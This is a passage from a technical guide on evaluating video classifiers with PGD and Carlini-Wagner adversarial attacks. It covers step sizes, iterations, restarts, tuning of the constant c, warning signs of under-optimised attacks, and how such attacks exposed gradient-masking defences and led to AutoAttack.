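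It is safer to use the formula as a starting point and compare robust accuracy at a few step sizes. Trying ε/8, ε/4, ε/2 and ε on 50 clips for 20 iterations each takes 4,000 gradient computations, about 5% of the number needed for a 20-iteration run on the 3,783 test videos of UCF-101. The PGD variants in AutoAttack avoid this choice by starting with a step size of 2ε and halving it when progress stalls, a rule that *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) also uses.

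### How many iterations, and when to stop

The least number of iterations follows from the geometry. A value that starts at its original level needs ε/α steps to reach the edge of the budget. With a random start it may begin at the wrong edge, in which case it needs 2ε/α. Kinfu and Vidal's formula gives these numbers:

| Budget, in 255ths | Step size, in 255ths | Steps from the original value | Steps from the opposite edge |
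|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 5 | 10 |

With this formula, ε/α = 5ε/(ε + 1), so a value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the edge in at most five steps from its original value, or ten from the opposite edge. Values whose gradients change sign along the way need more steps, and the attack also needs further steps to improve after reaching the edge.

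Kurakin and colleagues chose their iteration count with this distance in mind. For budgets up to 16/255, they used 1.25ε steps of 1/255 each, with ε in units of 1/255. At 8/255 that means ten steps, two more than the minimum needed to cover the distance. Plinskiy and colleagues run white-box attacks on video for 20 iterations at the same budget and describe this as standard.

Running PGD for barely enough steps to reach the edge of the budget can make a model look far more robust than it is. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues re-ran published tests of image defences whose original results were wrong in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). One test had used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, so even a pixel value that moved in the same direction at every step could change by only 0.030. The defence appeared to keep 48% accuracy under this attack, but its accuracy fell to 0% when the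 attack ran for 100 steps.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that white-box attacks on photographs with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. It suggests checking for convergence by doubling the number of iterations. If more attacks then succeed, the original run was too short.

A run can stop as soon as the model misclassifies the clip, since the clip already counts as a failure. This saves a lot of time on undefended models. The tester should continue if the video will later be rounded or compressed, because either step may undo a perturbation that has only just changed the label. Continuing also makes sense when comparing losses.

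Runs that do not stop early must return the best perturbation they found, not the last one, because the loss can fall along the way, as the large-step example showed. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the final point even when an earlier one had fooled the model. In their re-run of a test on a defence that randomly transforms each image, this happened on 33% of images.

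### Restarts

Each restart gives the attack another chance at a clip that has survived so far. The tester counts the clip as robust only if it survives every run. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits with different numbers of steps and runs:

| Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 40 | 93.2% |
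| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Longer runs and more runs each found errors that the other had missed. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that, for a classifier of small photographs, increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from 1,000 images, so sampling error may account for some of the drop.

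These results seem to conflict with another finding by Mądry and colleagues. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, although the perturbations were far apart. But a small difference in loss can change the label of an image close to the decision boundary, so restarts probably matter most for clips that narrowly survive the attack. Nobody has shown that losses cluster as tightly on video, where the search space is far larger.

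*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier research. Ten runs need not take ten times as much compute as one, because only the clips that have withstood every earlier run need another. If the first run breaks 98 of 100 clips, nine more runs on the other two bring the total to 118 single-clip runs instead of 1,000. A robust model takes much more compute to test. If 50 clips withstand the first run, the total could reach 550.

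*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starts are inefficient and that giving every input the same number of iterations wastes computation on hard ones. Its attack gives hard inputs lower priority to fool the model on as many inputs as possible within a fixed amount of computing. This suits a quick benchmark, but a tester who wants the tightest bound for one model has to spend the remaining computation on the hard inputs.

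### Memory and time

Every PGD iteration needs a full round of backpropagation, as *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) notes when discussing the computation needed to train on such attacks. The computation per clip is therefore roughly that of one forward and one backward pass, multiplied by the number of iterations and the number of runs. Ten runs of twenty iterations each take 200 rounds.

PGD on a video classifier uses a lot of memory because the backward pass needs the outputs of most layers. For a clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels, the perturbation takes up only 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per value. A single layer with 64 filters at full resolution produces 51 megabytes for the same clip, and a deep network has dozens of layers.

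In a convolutional network, doubling the number of frames roughly doubles time and memory. With attention, they can grow faster. If every patch attends to every other, going from 8 frames to 32 multiplies the number of comparisons by 16. TimeSformer's two-stage attention limits the increase to about 4.5 times.

Testers can save memory by attacking fewer clips at a time, or by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass, which takes longer. PGD does not use gradients for the network's weights, so testers should switch those gradients off too. Half-precision arithmetic also saves memory, but it can round very small gradients to zero, and PGD then stops changing the corresponding pixel values.

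Plinskiy and colleagues timed their attacks on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Averaged over attacks, one video took 2.3 seconds with TimeSformer and 35.7 seconds with ONE-PEACE, a large multimodal model. At those rates, attacking the 20,000 Kinetics-400 validation videos would take about 13 hours with TimeSformer and more than eight days with ONE-PEACE, which may explain why their main experiments use only 100 videos.

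Testers may also be tempted to cut iterations because the attack takes so much computation. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that a model may appear robust only because the attack was under-optimised. This may apply to TAdaFormer, which had the highest robust accuracy in their results, at 40.4%. Attacks on it used an average of 18.9 iterations, close to the limit of 20 for white-box attacks, so many of them must have run until they hit the limit. A longer run might have made the model misclassify more of the videos.

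### Dropout and batch normalisation

Some common layers, including dropout, behave differently in training and in use, and the software does not always switch them out of training mode automatically. Dropout randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training. If it stays on during an attack, each iteration computes the gradient of a slightly different network, so the steps partly cancel out. The final check uses yet another version of the network.

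Batch normalisation rescales internal values by their mean and variance. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, so the prediction for one clip depends on the other clips in the batch. A perturbation that works in the batch may then fail when the tester scores the clip alone. In training mode the layer usually also updates its stored averages on every forward pass, so the attack gradually alters the model under test.

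Switching the model to evaluation mode before the attack fixes both problems. To confirm this, the tester can run one clip twice, then once more in a batch with other clips. The clip's logits should match across all three runs, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Some defences use randomness deliberately, and evaluation mode may not turn it off. The attack then has to average the gradient over several random draws at each step. For the defence with random transformations, Pintor and colleagues combined this averaging with more iterations and code that returned the best point, and accuracy fell from 32% to 0%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests fixing the random choices first. If the attack still fails, the problem is probably in the attack.

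### Signs of a badly tuned run

Several basic comparisons reveal tuning errors. PGD should lower accuracy more than FGSM at the same budget, and a larger budget should never raise robust accuracy. The accuracy of Kinfu and Vidal's undefended network, for example, falls from 2.65% at 4/255 to 1.89% at 15/255. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every frame solid grey, so if accuracy stays above the level of random guessing, the attack is not working.

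If the loss curve is still climbing at the last iteration, the attack probably used too few iterations or too small a step. If the curve jumps up and down, the step is probably too large. Pintor and colleagues automated the check for a curve that is still climbing. Their check records the best loss so far at each iteration and flags the run if the last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement.

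In a well-tuned L∞ run, most values in the perturbation usually end at the edge of the budget or at the limit of the pixel range. If most of them have hardly moved from the random start, the steps were too small or the code left out the sign of the gradient. Without the sign, a step size of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.0001 move a pixel value by a millionth per iteration, or about 0.013/255 in 50 iterations. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the test of a defence that detects attacked images. After they restored the sign step and doubled the iterations to 100, accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

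A smooth loss curve that levels off suggests the attack is working well, but it is a poor measure of the model's robustness. Durgule recorded every iteration of PGD on 3,000 images per model. Adversarially trained models with clearly different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients were similarly stable from step to step. The iteration at which each image first fooled the model distinguished the models better. In a video test, a histogram of those iterations can be made from the same run. If many clips first fool the model near the end, more would probably do so in a longer run.

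## Running the Carlini-Wagner attack on a video classifier

The CW attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so one search per clip can show how robust accuracy varies across all budgets, while a PGD run tests a clip at only one. The CW attack takes far more computation than PGD and also requires choosing a constant, c, whose best value can depend on the number of frames.

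### The objective

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced three versions of the attack, for the L2, L∞ and L0 norms. The L2 version is the usual one. For a clip x, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x + δ) = max(margin of x + δ, −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second lowers the margin. The constant c sets how much the perturbation may grow for a given fall in the margin.

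This is the untargeted form. Carlini and Wagner used targeted attacks, for which f uses the highest logit of any other class minus the target's logit. They describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. On Kinetics-400, attacking every wrong class would take 399 searches per clip.

The confidence κ sets how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes. With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the margin reaches zero, so the perturbation ends at the boundary. With κ = 5, the attack continues until a wrong class leads by 5 logits. This takes a larger perturbation but makes it more likely to work on other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data and found that nearly all perturbations made for one also fooled the other once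 κ reached about 20.

A tester who wants the smallest perturbation should set κ to 0, but small changes to the input can easily undo a perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduced attacked photographs to 16 brightness levels per colour channel. The classifier then labelled 82–84% of the images from the L2 CW attack correctly, but only 4% of those from I-FGSM. Before the reduction, the classifier's average confidence was about 76% on the CW images and 99.7% on the I-FGSM images. Tests that compress or purify the attacked clips should therefore include runs with a positive κ.

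### Keeping the pixels valid

PGD clips the pixels to their valid range after every step. The CW attack instead replaces each pixel value with a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w. The attack can then adjust w with Adam, an optimiser that uses momentum and scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent gave equally good perturbations but took much longer. They also tried clipping the pixels instead of using tanh. They call this "projected gradient descent", but it has no perturbation budget and is not the PGD attack. With the margin loss, clipping worked about as well as tanh. The average L2 size of the perturbations on handwritten digits was 3.41 with clipping and 3.47 with tanh.

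The tanh formula makes very dark and very bright pixels hard to change because the curve is almost flat at both ends. With a learning rate of 0.01, 50 Adam steps can move a mid-grey value by roughly 59 of 255 brightness levels. Pure black would need an infinite w, so implementations usually shrink the range slightly, for instance by a factor of 0.999999. Even then, the same 50 steps move a black value by less than a thousandth of a brightness level, so a short run leaves black bars and night scenes almost unchanged.

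The learning rate also matters more on clips than on images. Adam's first step moves every w by about the learning rate, even where the gradient is small. At a learning rate of 0.01, this changes each mid-grey value by 1.3/255. If every value is mid-grey, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 1.9 on a single 224 × 224 frame and 11 on a 32-frame clip. To find a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 on the clip, the attack needs more iterations to shrink this initial perturbation, or a lower learning rate.

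### Why the loss uses logits

The margin keeps a useful gradient on very confident predictions, where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost disappears. Take the earlier archery clip, with logits of 6 for archery, 4 for golf and 1 for bowling. Multiplying all logits by 10 or 100 never changes which class wins, so it leaves the model's robustness the same. But it changes how strongly the cross-entropy loss responds to the golf logit:

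| Logits | Probability of archery | Change in cross-entropy per unit of golf logit | Change in margin per unit of golf logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −1 |
| 60, 40, 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | −1 |
| 600, 400, 100 | 1 to 86 decimal places | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −1 |

32-bit arithmetic rounds the value in the last row to zero, and half precision rounds values to zero from the second row on. L∞ PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can work when the gradient is tiny but not when it has been rounded to zero.

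Carlini and Wagner found logits of this size in a network trained with defensive distillation, a defence that makes the network extremely confident. The absolute values of its logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network, and its cross-entropy gradients often rounded to zero.

A gradient that varies widely in size causes another problem for the CW attack, because c stays fixed during each run. Carlini and Wagner found that the gradient of a cross-entropy loss averaged about one millionth at the clean image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the attack was therefore about a million times too large by the end. The attack then lowered the loss greedily and did little to keep the perturbation small. On handwritten digits, cross-entropy gave perturbations about 25% larger on average than the margin loss.

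### How large c has to be

If c is too small, the attack fails however long it runs. A linear model shows why. Suppose the margin near the clip is m + g · δ, where m is the margin of the clean clip and g is its gradient. The most efficient perturbation points directly against g. If its L2 size is s, it lowers the margin by s‖g‖, so with κ = 0 the objective up to the boundary is

s² + c(m − s‖g‖)

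The derivative with respect to s is 2s − c‖g‖, which is zero at s = c‖g‖/2. The boundary lies at s = m/‖g‖. The attack reaches it only if c‖g‖/2 is at least m/‖g‖, which means

c ≥ 2m / ‖g‖²

For any smaller c, the best value of the objective belongs to a perturbation that stops short of the boundary.

In the earlier frame-averaging model, ‖g‖² is about 0.15 for one frame and is inversely proportional to the number of frames. With a margin of 1, c must be at least 13 for one frame and 425 for 32 frames. The table shows the best perturbation for several values of c, without limits on pixel values.

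| c | 1 frame: L2 size | 1 frame: margin left | 32 frames: L2 size | 32 frames: margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0 | 14.6 | 0 |

With c set to 100 after tuning on images, the attack would work on single frames but move the clip less than a quarter of the distance needed to fool the model. The clip would seem robust, even though the same change per pixel value would fool the model in both cases.

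Real video models may behave differently. If the influence of each value shrinks only as 1/√T, where T is the number of frames, the threshold for c stays at 13. If it doesn't shrink at all, the threshold falls to 0.4 at 32 frames. In every case the threshold equals 2r²/m, where r is the L2 distance to the boundary, so clips that are easy to fool need only a small c. This fits the results on handwritten digits, where Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1.

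### Searching for c

A larger c avoids this failure but often gives larger perturbations than necessary. In a real network, the first steps with a large c mainly push toward misclassification and do little to limit the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best they found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

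Each clip needs its own search for c because margins and gradients differ between clips. A common implementation multiplies c by ten after every failure until the attack succeeds, then bisects between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. If the search starts at 0.001, it first succeeds on the 32-frame example at the seventh value, 1,000. A search limited to nine values then has only two left for refinement. If c were doubled instead, the ninth value would be only 0.256, and the search would end before the attack succeeded on this clip.

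Starting the search for c near the right value avoids most of this. One gradient computation on the clean clip gives m and g, and 2m/‖g‖² is a reasonable first guess for c, though it can be far off if a defence distorts the gradient.

The attack's success rate is also a useful check on its settings. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, the CW attack should succeed on almost every clip when the model is undefended. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the L2 attack succeeded on every image. If the attack fails on many clips, c is probably too small or the number of iterations too low.

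### Summing or averaging the squared distance

The value of c also depends on whether the code sums the squared changes or averages them. Software libraries often provide the mean squared error as a ready-made function, and it is easy to use it here. For a clip with d values, the objective then becomes ‖δ‖₂²/d + c · f. Multiplying it by d does not change which perturbation is best, and gives

‖δ‖₂² + c · d · f

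A given c in the averaged version is therefore equivalent to c × d in the summed version. The 32-frame clip has 4,816,896 values, so c = 0.001 with averaging corresponds to about 4,817 with summing, which is more than eleven times the threshold of 425. With summing, c = 0.001 is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the threshold. A paper that gives c without stating which version it used has not fully specified the attack.

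Averaging lets a value of c tuned on images carry over to clips, because the threshold in the frame-averaging model becomes 0.000088 for both 1 frame and 32. But it can also slow the attack by making the gradients very small. Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, when it divides by the size of the gradient. For mid-grey pixels in the 32-frame example, with c at the threshold, the first gradient is only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per value, so the constant cuts Adam's first step to about an eighth of its normal length.

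### The L∞ and L0 versions

To adapt the L2 attack to the L∞ norm, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold τ. Replacing the L2 distance term with the L∞ norm itself does not work because that norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent reduces one value while others grow. They start with τ = 1 and reduce it by 10% each time the attack finds a perturbation that stays below it. Getting from 1 to below 8/255 takes 33 reductions, each with its own optimisation.

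The L0 version minimises the number of changed pixels. It runs the L2 attack, finds the changed pixel that contributes least to the misclassification, freezes it at its original value and repeats until the attack fails. A 32-frame clip at 224 × 224 has 1.6 million pixels, so freezing them one at a time is impractical.

### From smallest perturbations to robust accuracy

For each clip, the L2 attack gives the size r of the smallest perturbation it found that changed the label. A clip the model already misclassifies has r = 0, and a clip on which the attack fails counts as robust at every budget. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of all clips with r above ε.

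Suppose ten clips have distances of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.5, and the attack fails on the tenth. The curve passes through these points:

| L2 budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 90% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 20% |

Like any result from an attack, the curve is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A tester can tighten this bound by running several attacks, including L2 PGD, and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each clip.

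Robust accuracy under the CW attack is hard to interpret without a limit on how much the attack can change the clip. Without a limit, accuracy should fall to nearly zero on any undefended model, so it doesn't measure how hard the model was to fool.

The average distance is a poor substitute for the curve because it usually excludes failed attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses on handwritten digits, a margin computed from probabilities gave an average distance of 3.22, lower than the 3.47 for a margin computed from logits. But the probability margin found a perturbation in only 44% of cases, compared with 100% for the logit margin. Its average is probably lower because it excludes the hard cases.

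The L∞ sizes of the saved perturbations also give an L∞ curve, but this bound is loose. In tests by Xu and colleagues on photographs, the L2 CW attack made changes with an average L∞ size of 5/255 to 8/255, compared with about 1/255 for I-FGSM. Part of this gap may be because the CW attacks were targeted and I-FGSM was not.

A tester can get a proper L∞ curve from PGD by searching for the smallest successful budget on each clip. Carlini and Wagner did this with I-FGSM to compare it with their own attacks. A binary search between 0 and 16/255 narrows the smallest budget to within an eighth of a brightness level in seven runs. At 20 iterations per run, that takes 140 gradient computations.

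Rounding can undo a perturbation that ends right at the boundary, so a tester working with ordinary video files should measure r after rounding. When rounding undid a perturbation, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the label flipped again. This always worked on their images, but a clip has millions of values to try, so a small positive κ is probably more practical.

### Running time compared with PGD

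A CW iteration costs about the same as a PGD iteration, but the CW attack needs more iterations and repeats them for every value of c. Xu and colleagues measured the time per photograph on an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card:

| Attack | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.2 |
| CW, L2 | 21–29 |
| CW, L∞ | 211–269 |
| CW, L0 | 608–979 |

Plinskiy and colleagues' attacks on TimeSformer took 2.3 seconds per video and averaged 13.3 iterations, or about 0.17 seconds per iteration. The table uses this rate to give rough time estimates for several schedules.

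| Schedule | Gradient computations per clip | Estimated time with TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 iterations | 10 | 2 seconds |
| PGD, 20 iterations, 10 runs | up to 200 | up to 34 seconds |
| CW, 9 values of c, 50 iterations each | 450 | 77 seconds |
| CW, 20 values of c, 10,000 iterations each | 200,000 | 9.4 hours |

Carlini and Wagner used the last schedule, with 10,000 iterations, when they compared loss functions on small images. They report that in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of the best result after 1,000 iterations, so most of the iterations were unnecessary. But 50 iterations may be too few, especially on a clip where the first step overshoots.

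In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) suggest fixing c to speed up the attack. This would make the nine-value schedule nine times faster, but on video it risks the failure described above. It is safer to save time by starting near 2m/‖g‖² and trying fewer values. They also recommend publishing the library version and all attack settings, which for the CW attack are κ, the learning rate, the number of values of c, the iterations for each and the starting value of c.

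### Using the CW loss inside PGD

PGD can use the margin in place of cross-entropy. The L∞ update then becomes

δ ← Π(δ − α · sign(∇margin(x + δ)))

Running PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss keeps PGD's budget and running time and needs neither the constant c nor the tanh change of variables. It also keeps working when confident predictions make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The code should leave out the loss's lower limit −κ or set κ high, because with κ = 0 the gradient becomes zero as soon as the predicted label changes, and the attack can't push the clip any further past the decision boundary.

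With only two classes, switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss makes almost no difference. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(−margin)), which always rises when the margin falls, so the gradients of both losses have the same sign for every pixel value unless a gradient rounds to zero.

With more classes, the two losses can favor different changes to the clip. The margin loss depends only on the wrong class with the highest logit, while cross-entropy gives every wrong class some weight. Suppose a clip has logits of 5 for archery, 3.9 for golf and 3.8 for bowling, and the attack can change one pixel value by up to 1 unit. Raising the value by 1 unit adds 1 to golf and subtracts 1.25 from bowling, and lowering it does the opposite. An attack using the margin loss raises the value because golf is the strongest wrong class, but golf reaches only 4.9 and the label stays the same. An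 attack using cross-entropy lowers the value because bowling responds more strongly, which brings bowling to 5.05 and changes the label.

A random start can make the margin loss work here. If the value starts at least 0.05 units below its original level, bowling is already ahead of golf and the attack moves in the right direction. Restarts therefore matter with this loss, and running PGD with both losses is safer still.

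In a results table, "CW" can mean either the full Carlini-Wagner attack or PGD with the CW loss. Mądry and colleagues, for example, used it for the latter. If the table gives an L∞ budget and a number of PGD steps, the result is probably from PGD, whereas results from the full attack are reported with values for c and κ.

### Use in video research

Many tests of video classifiers leave out the CW attack. *VCR-Bench* does not include it among its 14 attacks, and Jiang and colleagues did not use it for *VideoPure*. Its running time may be one reason. Jiang and colleagues report that one of the AutoAttack methods took 10.3 hours on a single video protected by a purifier, so they ran AutoAttack on only 30 videos.

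Other work uses I-FGSM. *Just One Moment* (2020) uses it to perturb single frames. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) combines it with flickering attacks, which change the overall colour of each frame, and with attacks on single frames and on random defences. None of these four works lists PGD with the CW loss as an attack. The term "optimisation-based" does not always mean the CW attack, since *Just One Moment* uses it for a different, earlier video attack.

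*FMVP* is an exception and runs the full L2 attack against C3D and I3D, on clips of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels. Its appendix describes a search over nine values of c, starting at 0.001, although the main results table labels the attack only "c = 0.001". The attack runs 50 Adam iterations for each value, with a learning rate of 0.01 and κ = 0. These settings come from FlowPure, a purification method for images.

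The search may not reach a large enough c if c grows too slowly. If the code sums the squared changes and doubles c after each failure, c ends at 0.256. For a clip with a margin of 5, under the linear model, the attack then succeeds only if the boundary lies within an L2 distance of 0.8, an average change of about 0.26/255 per value. If the code multiplies c by ten instead, c can reach 100,000, and the attack is then more likely to be limited by its 50 iterations.

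*FMVP* defines robust accuracy as the share of successfully attacked clips that the purifier restores, so it excludes clips on which the CW attack fails instead of counting them as robust. The paper reports neither the sizes of its CW perturbations nor the undefended models' accuracy under the attack, so its CW results can't be plotted on a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget.

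## Why PGD and CW became standard tests, and how a weak test is recognised

The CW attack became a standard test because it broke a defence that had looked almost perfect. PGD became one because it needed little computation and because the defence built on it still worked when other defences failed. Nearly all of this work was done on image classifiers, mostly using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

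### How the CW attack broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same design. The first is trained with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. Its output probabilities for the training images then become the labels for the second network, which is trained at the same temperature. Dividing by T during training makes the second network's logits about T times larger than usual, so its cross-entropy gradients often vanish when T is set back to 1 for use.

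In the original MNIST tests of defensive distillation, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM. That same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner made three small changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the inputs to the softmax. Their attack reached a targeted success rate of 96.4% on MNIST while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

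A month later, Carlini and Wagner ran the full CW attack on distilled networks with T = 100. It succeeded on every image under all three norms. They also compared the average size of the perturbations with those for ordinary networks, using randomly chosen target classes:

| Test | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
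| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.013 (3.3/255) | 0.023 (5.9/255) |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the distances nearly doubled, but an average of 5.9/255 is still within the usual budget of 8/255. Raising the temperature T didn't help either. As T went from 1 to 100 on MNIST, an older attack failed more often, but the distance found by the L2 CW attack stayed about the same (its correlation with T was −0.05).

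Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the defended model's gradients. They attacked an ordinary digit classifier with a high confidence κ and tried the resulting images on a distilled one. At κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled it. They therefore asked designers of new defences to test both the L2 attack on the defended model and the transfer of high-confidence examples from an undefended one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the CW attack later got past ten methods for detecting attacked images.

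### Mądry and colleagues' case for PGD

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better perturbations than PGD. They based this on five images from each dataset, on which their 100,000 random starts had reached similar losses with both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD also resists every other "first-order" attack, a category that includes nearly all practical ways of optimising a neural network's input.

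They also ran PGD with the CW loss on the adversarially trained networks, and it lowered accuracy no further than cross-entropy did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the CW loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. On MNIST, accuracy after 40 steps was 94.0% with the CW loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy.

The random starts show that PGD gives consistent results, but not that it finds the worst perturbation. Every run used the same algorithm and the same loss, so a flaw in either would affect all of them. For example, on a distilled network whose cross-entropy gradients round to zero, PGD would barely move from any start. The final losses would cluster tightly near zero even though the attack had failed.

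Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that PGD might miss isolated perturbations with much higher losses. Their conjecture also does not cover attacks that don't use gradients. The conjecture was reasonable for networks with informative gradients, but many later defences had gradients that misled the attacker.

### Defences that only hid their gradients

Gradient masking makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

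Some of the defences contained steps with no usable derivative, such as rounding or compression. In this case Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence g cleans the input before the classifier f sees it, so that g(x) is close to x. The attack runs g normally on the way forward, then treats it as if it did nothing on the way back:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

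The approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. BPDA matters for video because purification defences have the same structure.

Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over several random draws to attack defences that randomly changed the input or the network. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The last group of defences ran a network many times in a loop, which made gradients through the whole loop vanish or explode. An attacker can get around this by searching directly among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged, or by using BPDA to avoid computing the loop's gradient.

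The table compares accuracy in the original papers with accuracy under the new attacks. Budgets were L∞ 0.031 (about 8/255), except for the image transformations, which had an L2 budget.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
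| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purifies images with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |

A weak attack can make a harmful change look like an improvement. The original test suggested that thermometer encoding greatly improved robustness, but adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, more than it did with the encoding added. The designers of random resizing had considered an attack that averaged over many more random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran that attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

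The two defences without masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed robustness. That result did more for PGD's reputation than the random starts had, because Athalye and colleagues were trying to break the defence and knew how to work around masked gradients.

### AutoAttack

Tailoring an attack to each defence takes skill, and the people testing a defence are usually the ones who designed it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, offers a fixed test that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

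- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, for 100 iterations.
- APGD-DLR is the same algorithm with a different loss. It targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits in turn, for 100 iterations each.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as the CW attack does. It also tries nine target classes.
- Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

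The automatic step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it continues from the best perturbation so far. In a run of 100 iterations, the first three checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41 and 57. With a budget of 8/255, the step therefore can't fall to 2/255 before iteration 57, and Kinfu and Vidal found that the best value on video was close to 2/255. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so a run of 20 iterations has at most eight with steps that small.

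The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss stays the same when all logits grow by the same factor, whereas cross-entropy and the CW loss change. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −margin / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the earlier archery clip, with logits of 6, 4 and 1, this gives −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives −0.4. The targeted version in AutoAttack uses a slightly different denominator but is also unaffected by such scaling.

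Croce and Hein kept every setting the same across datasets, norms and models. To test the automatic step size, they compared it with six versions of PGD that used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. The automatic version beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 models trained for L∞ robustness when the attacks used cross-entropy loss, and on 37 when they used the CW loss.

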